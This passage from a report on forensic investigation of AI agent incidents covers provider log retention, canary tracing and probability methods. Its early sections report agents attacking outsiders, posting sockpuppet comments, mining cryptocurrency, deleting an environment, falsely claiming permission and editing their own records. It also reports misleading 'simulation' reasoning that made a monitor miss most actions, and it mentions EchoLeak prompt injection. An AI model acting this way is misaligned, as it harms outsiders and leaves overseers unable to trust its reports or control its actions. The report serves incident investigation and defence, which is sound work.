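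Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several developers behaved in similar ways. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The following month, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in simulated tests, OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than its two predecessors did. An investigator who knows which model was involved can use such results to judge how plausible it is that the model acted alone. The percentages aren't reliable odds for a real incident, though, because such tests often put models in situations that encourage them to misbehave.

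### What a model's reasoning can prove

An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing investigators have to a record of what it was thinking during an incident. At Hugging Face, this reasoning was evidence against the agents, because many of them had written that the target was out of bounds. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the reasoning was mostly an excuse, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

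Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after about 1 in 100 of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation led it to a different conclusion.

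Investigators can also pause a transcript, insert a question and see how the model answers. The answers depend heavily on how they ask. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13 percent of the time in ordinary questioning, and 27 percent of the time when the question promised that no operator would read the reply. When researchers followed an admission of some risk by asking why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access the company's system in 75 percent of its answers. When then asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

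Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was misleading anyone. Its researchers tried to read the model's internal activity and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation. But the tools they used can produce false readings, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Its staff disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

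Misleading reasoning can also cause monitoring software to miss misbehaviour. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as allowed. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Investigators would still be wrong to discard the reasoning, since the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm.

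An agent's statements about its plans are easier to check than its statements about its beliefs. In the AISI case, the agent decided to post a supportive comment from a second account a few minutes after its own reply, so that the comment would look independent. The comment then appeared, and the agent thanked the second account for it. These actions confirm the plan and are strong evidence that the agent meant to mislead whoever was reading. No action could confirm in the same way that the agent thought those readers were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that it is in a simulation.

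### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on Alibaba's ROME model, recounts that staff met urgently early one morning after a firewall raised serious alerts about the servers where they were training the model. Some of the traffic was probing internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. Criminals often hijack powerful servers for mining, so the team at first mistook this for an ordinary security incident, caused by either misconfigured network controls or an intruder.

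The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. Staff compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code. The agent had connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining, though none of its tasks called for either. The paper describes this as a side effect of training the agent by trial and error.

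A single alert while the agent was active would have proved little, since an agent in training is busy for much of the day. Repeated matches at irregular times are much more convincing, because an intruder would have had to be active only when the agent was. They don't rule out a hijacked agent, so it would help to know who would have received the coins. An address belonging to a known criminal would point to an outsider, but the paper doesn't identify one. It also gives no dates for the alerts, so readers can't tell how long the team spent looking for an intruder.

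### Amazon's December outage

The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that an AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. One employee told the paper that engineers had let AI resolve problems without intervening, and that the resulting outages were small but entirely foreseeable.

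Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". The interruption was limited to one region and one tool, which customers use to examine their spending. Amazon said that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It has since required a second person to review such access.

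The two accounts agree on quite a lot, since Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved and the newspaper's sources did not dispute that the permissions were wrong. Amazon blames the permissions because correcting them would have prevented the outage whatever tool the engineer was using. The sources blame the agent's decision and the engineers' willingness to let it act unsupervised, because a person with the same permissions might not have deleted anything. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions mattered, but it doesn't rule out the agent's choice as another cause.

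Neither side published the details needed to tell whether this was an ordinary fault or autonomous AI action. If the engineer asked for the deletion, or read the proposal and approved it, the outage was an operator's mistake. If the engineer gave Kiro a general repair job and it chose to delete the environment, then an AI chose the harmful act, however carelessly the permissions were set. Kiro's transcript and the record of approvals would probably show which happened. Amazon has those records, but it also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that the operator made a mistake. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and their motives are unknown.

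### Who held the deciding evidence

| Case | First explanation | Latest explanation | Who held the deciding evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | A test wrongly connected to the internet | The same error, plus misaligned behaviour | Anthropic | About 3 months to find the earliest; 41 days more from the first published verdict to the second |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | None, as nobody had noticed it | Similar, but only after a preliminary assessment | Anthropic | About 7 months to find |
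| AISI | Unusual data transfers | Agents acting outside the test; their beliefs remain uncertain | AISI | Up to 3 days to the alert, then minutes to find the agent's activity |
| Alibaba | Badly set controls or an intruder | The agent in training | Alibaba | Not published |
| Amazon | An AI agent's decision, according to the newspaper's sources | Disputed; Amazon blames user error | Amazon | About 2 months until the public heard of it |

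In every row, the operator held the deciding evidence and also had the most to lose from the answer. Anthropic and AISI published findings that embarrassed them, which makes their accounts more believable. Outsiders would never have heard of the January incident if Anthropic had kept it quiet, and they can't count similar cases at companies that haven't searched for them.

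## Provider logs, account records and other forensic evidence

Unlike the organisations that investigated their own agents, a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the incident has to collect evidence from several organisations, some of which delete it within weeks. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can do this for a single incident, as they do with human attackers, but worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

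### Who holds which record

| Holder | Records | What they can show | How long they last | How investigators get them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Commands, file changes, source addresses | What the intruder did and when | The victim decides; often 90 days | Immediately |
| Hosting, relay and cloud companies | Customer accounts, connection records | Who rented a machine, or lost control of it | Varies | By asking, if the company is also a victim; otherwise by legal demand |
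| Model provider | Prompts and outputs | The agent's instructions and its replies | Usually about 30 days; not at all under zero retention | By legal demand or emergency disclosure |
| Model provider | Account, payment and usage records | Who paid for the model and when they used it | Varies | As above |
| Operator | Task, settings, schedule, transcripts | Whether anyone asked for the harmful act | Until somebody deletes them; some logs last a day | By asking, or with a search warrant |

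By default, OpenAI keeps logs of its business customers' use of its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. The logs can include prompts, responses and the labels that automatic classifiers gave them. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect someone from harm. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, with an exception for some customers.

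Prompts kept for only thirty days may be gone before a victim notices the break-in. A victim that noticed as quickly as the median in Mandiant's investigations would have about two weeks to find the right provider before the first day's prompts were deleted. In the median espionage case, those prompts would have been gone for three months when the victim noticed.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenAI treats account and billing information separately from this content, so investigators might still learn who paid for an agent's model, but not what the agent was asked to do.

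OpenAI and Anthropic are now developing systems that leave the content with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for misuse across many requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer decides whether to share anything else. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, in which warnings go to the customer's staff. The Stack reports that customers will be able to store the data under their own retention policies.

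These systems should help when a thief is using a customer's account, because the customer will want to investigate. They help less when the customer is the suspect, because the best evidence of intent would then be in the suspect's own storage.

### Getting records in an emergency

In some emergencies, US law lets a provider give the contents of communications to a government agency without a court order. According to the text published by FindLaw, the provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The 2010 edition of the law from the US Government Publishing Office has the same exception for customer records. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* applies much the same test.

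A hospital outage could qualify, but the payment failure in the invented case and the Binance theft probably wouldn't. The law also leaves the decision to the provider. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Under ordinary legal process, it disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for other records. Emergency requests rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. These figures don't show how quickly OpenAI answered or whether any request concerned an agent.

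An agency can also send a preservation request, which asks the provider to keep records while the agency obtains legal authority to see them. Anthropic received seven of these in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts, and no emergency requests. Preservation requests can't recover content the provider never kept, but they seem especially useful early in an investigation because they can stop the 30-day deletion before anyone has established who was responsible.

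Private victims usually have a slower route. OpenAI (2026) requires them to serve a valid civil request and, where legal and appropriate, notifies the user before disclosing anything. A guilty operator could use that warning to wipe a machine. But the GPO text allows a provider to give customer records, though not the contents of messages, to people outside government, so a provider that wanted to help could identify an account holder fairly quickly if its contracts and other privacy laws allowed it.

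### Tracing a command back to its origin

Gruber and Hilgert installed the agent software OpenClaw on a test computer, gave it known tasks and compared copies of the disk before and after each one. If the payment company's agent runs on OpenClaw, an investigator could use their map of the files to work backwards from the outage.

The payment server's log shows that the maintenance account changed a transfer limit at 9.39 p.m. The investigator looks in the agent's transcript for a tool call at that time and finds the exact command. The call's result, in a later entry with the same identifying code, shows that the command worked. The model's reasoning just before the call includes a remark that the limit is slowing the queue.

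The investigator then looks for the request that led to this reasoning. Messages sent through an app such as Telegram can include the sender's name and account number and the time sent. If no message explains the command, the investigator checks the agent's scheduled tasks, because someone may have set one up weeks earlier. Gruber and Hilgert sort the possible results into four classes, illustrated here with the payment agent.

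| Class | What the investigator might find |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The manager wrote, "Raise the transfer limits" |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | The manager wrote, "Finish the backlog by midnight" |
| Started by the agent | No message or scheduled task led to the change, and the agent proposed it in its reasoning |
| Indeterminate | The messages are missing, or the agent relied on a memory file that somebody has since changed |

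An entry labelled as a user message may not have come from a person. When an OpenClaw agent gives part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript records the assignment as a user message. The investigator has to find the main agent's transcript to see who wrote the assignment.

The scale describes where an action came from, not whether anyone intended harm. The manager could have ordered the new limits by mistake. The scale also has no obvious class for a hijacked agent. If the agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a customer's email, its user didn't ask for the change, but the agent didn't come up with it either.

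OpenClaw keeps a running log separate from its transcripts, which can reveal tampering if it contains a tool call that is missing from the transcript. But when OpenClaw starts up, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so an engineer who restarts the agent on Monday morning could erase Saturday night's log. The transcripts are harder to lose, because deleting a session only renames its transcript file.

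Even a complete set of files leaves gaps. OpenClaw doesn't store the full text the model was given before each decision. Some providers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 showed that written reasoning can be misleading. Running the agent again may not reproduce what it did, since Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes a change to a file of regular duties.

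Their study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and they already knew what they had asked the agent to do. They didn't test how often an investigator without that knowledge would choose the right class, or how well the method works after someone has tried to remove traces from the machine.

### How access limits the conclusion

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how three investigators can study the same incident and reach conclusions of very different strength. In the case, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has white-box access, which includes the model's internal files and training data, so it can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence.

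The firm has grey-box access, meaning it can see its own logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the inside of the model. It finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's library doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator has black-box access, so it can see only what goes into the assistant and what comes out. It can show that the assistant behaves badly but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. The provider has also updated the model since the incident.

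Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. Data in the memory of the chips running a model may disappear between requests, and the text assembled for the model is usually lost too unless someone set up a recording beforehand. Training data lasts much longer and is often the best evidence of what went wrong inside a model. Usually only the developer has it, however, so the organisation harmed first may be unable to get it.

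To deal with silent updates, they want a verifiable, time-stamped record of the exact model version and settings behind each observed behaviour. No standard tool yet provides this, and they haven't tested their wider procedure on a collection of real investigations. Their confidence ratings also don't account for the investigator's interests. The provider in the example traces the problem to its own model, but a real provider might prefer to blame the firm's documents.

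### Which records to keep

A transcript shows what an agent did, but finding out why may require records of how developers built it. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or hidden text; and cognitive errors. A cognitive error, in their sense, is a visible failure to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice. They use the term without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

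Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to identify the instructions as untrustworthy or had identified them as untrustworthy and followed them anyway. Microsoft would need Copilot's reasoning and the prompts to find out, and the two failures might need different fixes.

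They ask developers to keep complete inputs and outputs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation begins or if an agent does risky work such as managing money. Developers should also record changes to each model version, and the errors and state of the tools that agents use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds to this list each read and write of an agent's memory, messages between agents, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. The identity record could show whether the payment agent was using the manager's permissions or its own.

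The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rules don't specifically require logs to include tool calls, changes to memory or tasks passed between agents. Six months may be too short if an attacker gradually plants misleading material in an agent's memory.

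### Objections to keeping more

Keeping logs longer creates its own risks. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice and trade secrets, often about people who have never dealt with the AI company. Thieves can steal whatever a company stores, and courts can demand it. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI says it normally removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

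Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies found it difficult to use models with data retention, especially in regulated industries. Some have to notify all their customers when they add a company that stores their data. Anthropic defends retention by arguing that checking each request separately isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts.

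*Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in an incident report. It therefore distinguishes the evidence a company stores from the much smaller amount it publishes. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest redacting public reports while keeping fuller logs for investigators. Publishing less helps keep people's information from becoming public, but a thief who gets into the stored logs could still take it.

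Keeping account records longer than prompts would be a reasonable compromise, because account records can help identify an operator while revealing less about what people wrote. They wouldn't help much in establishing intent, since investigators need the prompts for that.

### Finding the account behind an agent

To connect what a victim sees with an account at a provider, Chocron and colleagues use a canary, a distinctive signal that investigators leave for the agent to read. The method has four steps:

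1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, secretly chooses one or more signals and puts them in a message to the agent or on a page it is likely to visit.
2. It notes when the agent read them and asks each participating provider to search a short period around that time.
3. The provider checks which sessions contain enough of the signals.
4. The provider reviews the matching accounts. It can then warn or suspend the operator, or give the results to the authorised body.

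The simplest signal is an unusual reference number. In the tests, an exact search found every such number that reached the model unchanged. A long enough passage of ordinary text also works if it appears in no other session. If the provider still has the prompts, a victim might therefore be able to search them for an unusual filename that an agent read during an attack, even after the agent is gone.

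An operator who wants to hide can reword everything before the model reads it, so Chocron and colleagues use combinations of broader features, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. In the tests below, they planted five features and counted a session as a match if it contained at least four of them, or at least three for conversations. In the targeted version, the operator knew all the possible features but not which ones the investigators had chosen.

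| Type of agent | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After general rewording | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-reading | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches are a serious problem for a large provider. If 10,000 other conversations were active at the time, a rate of 1.5 percent would produce 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter test, requiring six of nine planted features, would reduce that to about 20 but would find only 79 percent of marked conversations. Someone would need to review the resulting list, and suspending every account on it would be reckless. If the agent were still reachable, planting a second set of signals would probably shorten the list.

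An operator who tried to evade the stricter test by discarding every conversation that might contain enough features would lose 84 percent of unmarked conversations. That would ruin most scams, but a hacker interested in only one target might accept a similar loss.

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on artificial conversations, stored web pages and 15 hacking exercises, not on a provider's live traffic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Providers can use the method only if they have the prompts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems could perhaps search storage that customers control, but neither company offers this to outside investigators in its announcement.

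Registering agents in advance would be more direct. Each agent would show the sites it visited an identifier, like a car's number plate, which a victim could use to look up its operator. This might work well for careless operators, but criminals could remove the identifier or steal somebody else's. Chocron and colleagues' method avoids registration, so ordinary operators don't have to identify themselves to every site.

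### When the records don't lead to the operator

Chocron and colleagues' method can trace an open-weight model only when another company hosts it and keeps logs. If the operator runs the model on a private machine, investigators have to find that machine through network records, payments or informants. If they find it, it could hold better evidence than a provider's logs, because the agent software may have saved the model's full reasoning.

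If the account used in an incident was stolen, tracing it leads investigators to its owner, who is another victim. Anthropic says some recent misuse attempts involved stolen customer credentials, and its new system is meant to flag signs of this. The owner can help separate the thief's activity from normal use, but identifying the thief still requires evidence such as login addresses.

When access to a model is resold, investigators have another company to check. The model provider may know only the business that built a product on its model, not the person using that product. Cloud companies can also stand between the operator and the provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to allow data sharing with the provider before they can use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That gives investigators a second place to look for prompts, but the reseller may still be the only company that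 knows its customer's name.

Agents can also alter their own records, as METR found after the Hugging Face attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends storing the full context in a form that nobody can change unnoticed. Sending copies to a system the agent can't reach would protect entries from later editing, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from creating a misleading entry. Researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that agents' incident records are complete.

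When a provider investigates itself, outsiders need more than its written report. Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators secure access, at the company's offices or through a special connection, to the same model version and software as in the incident. METR learned a lot this way when it visited OpenAI, but even with excellent access to a model, investigators may have to trust the company to hand over all the relevant transcripts.

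## Tests of methods for judging causes under time pressure

Provider records can take days to arrive, and responders usually have to say something about the cause long before then. Intelligence analysts also have to weigh several explanations on incomplete evidence and report their conclusion to an official who may act on it. Researchers have tested some of the methods analysts use, and the best-known one did poorly.

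### A matrix for the invented outage

People often pick the explanation they already suspect and look for evidence that fits it. Much of that evidence fits other explanations equally well, so collecting more of it proves little. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out a method for avoiding this mistake, called analysis of competing hypotheses. It concentrates on the evidence against each explanation. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the work into eight steps:

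1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence, including anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Make a table and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations.
5. Rank the explanations, putting the one with the least evidence against it first.
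6. Check how the ranking would change if an important piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the winner.
8. Say what future discoveries would change the ranking.

The table below applies step 3 to the payment outage. The engineer found the first three clues straight away. The others are invented examples of what the engineer might find in the following hour.

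| Clue | Ordinary fault | Human using AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hundred changes in a minute | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Data going to an outside cloud service | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Eleven minutes of missing records | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No update or backup was due that night | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The company itself rents the outside storage | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
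| No ransom demand after an hour | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The three clues that alarmed the engineer do not help the engineer choose between the explanations. Heuer compares this sort of evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Filling in the table is useful because it prompts the engineer to look for evidence that would differ between the explanations, such as the update schedule or the name on the storage account.

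One piece of evidence contradicts an ordinary fault, two contradict a human using AI, and none contradicts an AI acting alone. But Heuer treats this count as only a rough ranking because some contradictions are much weaker than others. A gang might wait until Monday to ask for money, so an hour without a ransom demand is very weak evidence against a human using AI. The update schedule may also be incomplete. If a colleague remembers an unrecorded update, nothing contradicts an ordinary fault either.

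The explanation that an AI acted alone may have ranked first simply because it is hard to contradict. Investigators know so little about what an agent would do that almost any clue seems consistent with one. The table also can't account for the fact that most outages are ordinary faults.

Heuer's advice about missing evidence is more useful. He notes that an explanation can be unproven without being disproved, and advises analysts to ask whether they would expect to see evidence before they report that there is none. In 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, but a country hiding its preparations would also have shown none. Similarly, the engineer's logs contain no order from a person to attack the payment system. She can conclude almost nothing from this, because such an order would be in the agent's transcript or on somebody else's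 computer.

### Trials with analysts and students

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session and then used it. The other half chose their own approach.

All the participants had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They also knew which of the characteristics the man had. The right answer, calculated from these figures, was a tribe he had a 46 percent chance of belonging to.

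Of the analysts using the method, 36 percent chose that tribe, compared with 33 percent of the others. Guessing would have produced 25 percent. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using the method took account of the size of the tribes, whereas 13 of the other 25 did. The outage table has the same weakness, since it leaves out how common faults are.

The method's one clear benefit was that more analysts considered how well each clue separated the tribes. Twenty of the 25 using it did so, compared with eight of the others. But they often failed to make use of this, and nine of them reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

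Most of the trained analysts also didn't follow the instructions fully. Only five ranked the tribes purely by the evidence against them, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested the method as analysts use it in practice, which differs slightly from the method Heuer described. This makes the trial more relevant to an incident team, whose members probably wouldn't have had more than half a day's training either.

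Other trials have been similarly discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that people's existing beliefs affected how they assessed new evidence. The method reduced this bias in participants without analytic experience but not in experienced ones, who had shown less of it to begin with. The trial had only 24 participants, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

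A later experiment tested the version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give too much weight to information presented first or last. Because the experiment was small, it had a less than even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it is weak evidence that the method has no effect.

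*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what else to find out. Students who had learned the method and those who had not both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for the method to correct. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they had used its table.

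### Rescaling and averaging

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than the method did. The analysts also estimated the probability that the man belonged to each of the four tribes. He could belong to only one, so the four answers should have added up to 100 percent. The total averaged 177 percent among analysts using the method and 154 percent among the others. When they were asked only whether the man came from a friendly tribe or a hostile one, the two answers added up to almost exactly 100 percent.

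People seem to give an explanation more total probability when it is split into parts. An incident briefing could easily make AI look more likely than it should by listing several AI explanations separately, such as an AI under human direction, a hijacked agent and an agent with an absent operator, while grouping every hardware failure, software bug and typing mistake under "fault".

Rescaling the answers so that they added up to 100 percent reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and most of the benefit of averaging came from combining the answers of two or three people. Part of this improvement is automatic, because averages avoid extreme numbers, and averaging random answers also reduced the error. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random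 answers didn't do.

Responders could rescale and average their probability estimates in a couple of minutes. Suppose an engineer puts the probability of an ordinary fault at 60 percent, a human using AI at 50 percent and an AI acting alone at 30 percent. These add up to 140 percent, so the engineer divides each by 1.4 to bring the total to 100, which gives about 43, 36 and 21 percent. Two colleagues write down their own estimates without conferring and rescale them in the same way, and the team averages the three sets. Averaging won't help if all three people have misunderstood the same log.

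### How far the trials apply in an emergency

None of these trials tested people in conditions like those of an engineer working at 10 p.m. with the restaurants' card machines down. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can involve time pressure, high stakes and misleading evidence, but they see no reason why the method should do better in those conditions when it failed on an easier problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government, include how time pressure affects the quality of intelligence analysis in a list of research questions.

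I would expect less of the method in an emergency too — 

eight steps take time that an on-call engineer may not have. On the other hand, the tribe task supplied every explanation and every piece of evidence in advance. During an outage, much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the right explanation and knowing where to look, and the tribe task couldn't show whether the early steps help with that.

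Results from students may still be informative. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which combines earlier experiments on how the order of evidence biases judgment, finds no compelling sign that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. But it also finds that the effect of order probably depends on how much information people have, how much they rely on memory and whether they are accountable for their answer. All three are likely to differ between a classroom and an emergency.

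*Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes repeating analysis of competing hypotheses in rounds during a cyber incident, using each round to identify evidence that would disprove an explanation. This suits an outage better than a single long exercise, but it is only a proposal and, like the original method, doesn't account for how common each cause is.

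An AI system could fill in such a table in seconds, but this is useful only if its judgements are sound. The AI classifier used after the Hugging Face attack doesn't show whether they are, because nobody checked its labels carefully. The decoy experiments by Pasquini and colleagues had known answers, but they tested only whether the attacking model could be identified. Working out whether a person ordered the attack is harder. A fair test of an AI investigator would need incidents that the AI had not read about and whose causes were known, including ordinary faults that looked like attacks.

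### Words for probability and confidence

Once responders have an estimate, they still have to describe it. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the office that oversees the agencies. The directive ties each expression to a range:

| Expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
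| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence is separate from the probability they assign to an event, such as a 70 percent chance that a person directed the attack. Confidence describes the basis for that estimate, including the quality and quantity of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Two teams could both say 70 percent, but a team that had studied full transcripts of similar incidents would have grounds for more confidence than one that had glanced at a log. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

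Reporting confidence separately from probability hasn't worked very well. A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, found that agencies disagreed about what justified high, moderate or low confidence, and that officials struggled to understand the labels. Confidence and probability also overlap, because weak evidence ought to prevent an extreme probability. According to the paper, it is nonsensical to say that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement.

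Readers misunderstand the probability words too, even when they have the definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used sentences from reports by the UN climate panel, which defines "very likely" as more than 90 percent and "very unlikely" as less than 10 percent. British and Australian participants could consult these definitions while reading, but only 27 and 25 percent of their best estimates fell within the intended ranges.

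The researchers then based new ranges on how an American group naturally understood the words. These did better, but still matched only 40 to 50 percent of the British and Australian estimates. Ho and colleagues also compared the American intelligence list with the one British defence intelligence was using. The two gave different ranges for every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20 to 45 percent in the American list and 15 to 20 percent in the British one.

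Analysts and officials in the same country can also disagree about what a probability term means. In an old CIA survey, analysts most often took "highly likely" to mean 90 percent, and policy staff 80 percent. A first statement about an outage may go to engineers, ministers and a foreign AI company, so it should give a percentage alongside any such term.

### Updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule

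Heuer suggested that analysts could replace the marks in the table with numbers by asking how probable each clue would be if a given explanation were true. Bayes' rule combines those numbers with the probability of each explanation before the clue arrived:

new probability = (old probability × likelihood of the clue) ÷ total of these products for all explanations

Suppose the starting probabilities for the invented outage are 90 percent for a fault, 9.5 percent for a human using AI and 0.5 percent for an AI alone. These numbers are illustrative, though a high figure for faults fits the European telecom data. The engineer then learns that somebody had stolen the maintenance password. If the outage were a fault, the theft would be an unlikely coincidence, so its likelihood is 0.01 in that case. Such a theft would be common in either kind of AI attack, so its likelihood is 0.8 for both.

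The three products are 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, 0.095 × 0.8 = 0.076 and 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, which total 0.089. Dividing each by the total gives about 10, 85 and 4.5 percent. Repeating the calculation for two more clues gives the rest of the table.

| Evidence so far | Likelihoods (fault, human, AI alone) | Ordinary fault | Human using AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
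| Stolen credentials | 0.01, 0.8, 0.8 | 10% | 85% | 4.5% |
| Thousands of machine-speed actions | 0.01, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.5% | 80.5% | 19% |
| Provider records showing no human instruction | 0.5, 0.02, 0.9 | 1% | 8.5% | 90% |

The stolen password nearly rules out a fault, but it is equally likely whether an AI acted alone or a human used one. Machine speed favours an AI acting alone over a human using AI by 4.5 to 1. The provider's records favour it by 45 to 1, which reverses the answer, but only because the earlier clues had made a fault so unlikely. If the records were the only evidence, the probability of a fault would still be about 99 percent, because an ordinary fault also involves no human instructions.

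The starting probability that an AI acted alone is the hardest to justify, because nobody has a reliable count of such incidents. The next table varies it, keeping the probability of a fault at 90 percent and adjusting the probability of a human using AI so that the total stays at 100 percent.

| Starting probability of AI alone | After credentials and speed | After provider records as well |
|---|---|---|
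| 0.05% | 2% | 47% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 90% |
| 5% | 82% | 99% |

The answer depends mostly on this guess until the provider replies. The guess matters less after that, but at its lowest value, a human using AI is still about as likely to have caused the incident as an AI acting alone.

The result also depends on how far the provider's records can be trusted. The figure of 0.02 means that only one human-directed attack in fifty would leave records with no human instruction. An instruction might be missing because the operator gave it through another account or because the agent altered its transcript. If one human-directed attack in five left no instruction in the records, the final probability that an AI acted alone would drop from 90 percent to 51 percent.

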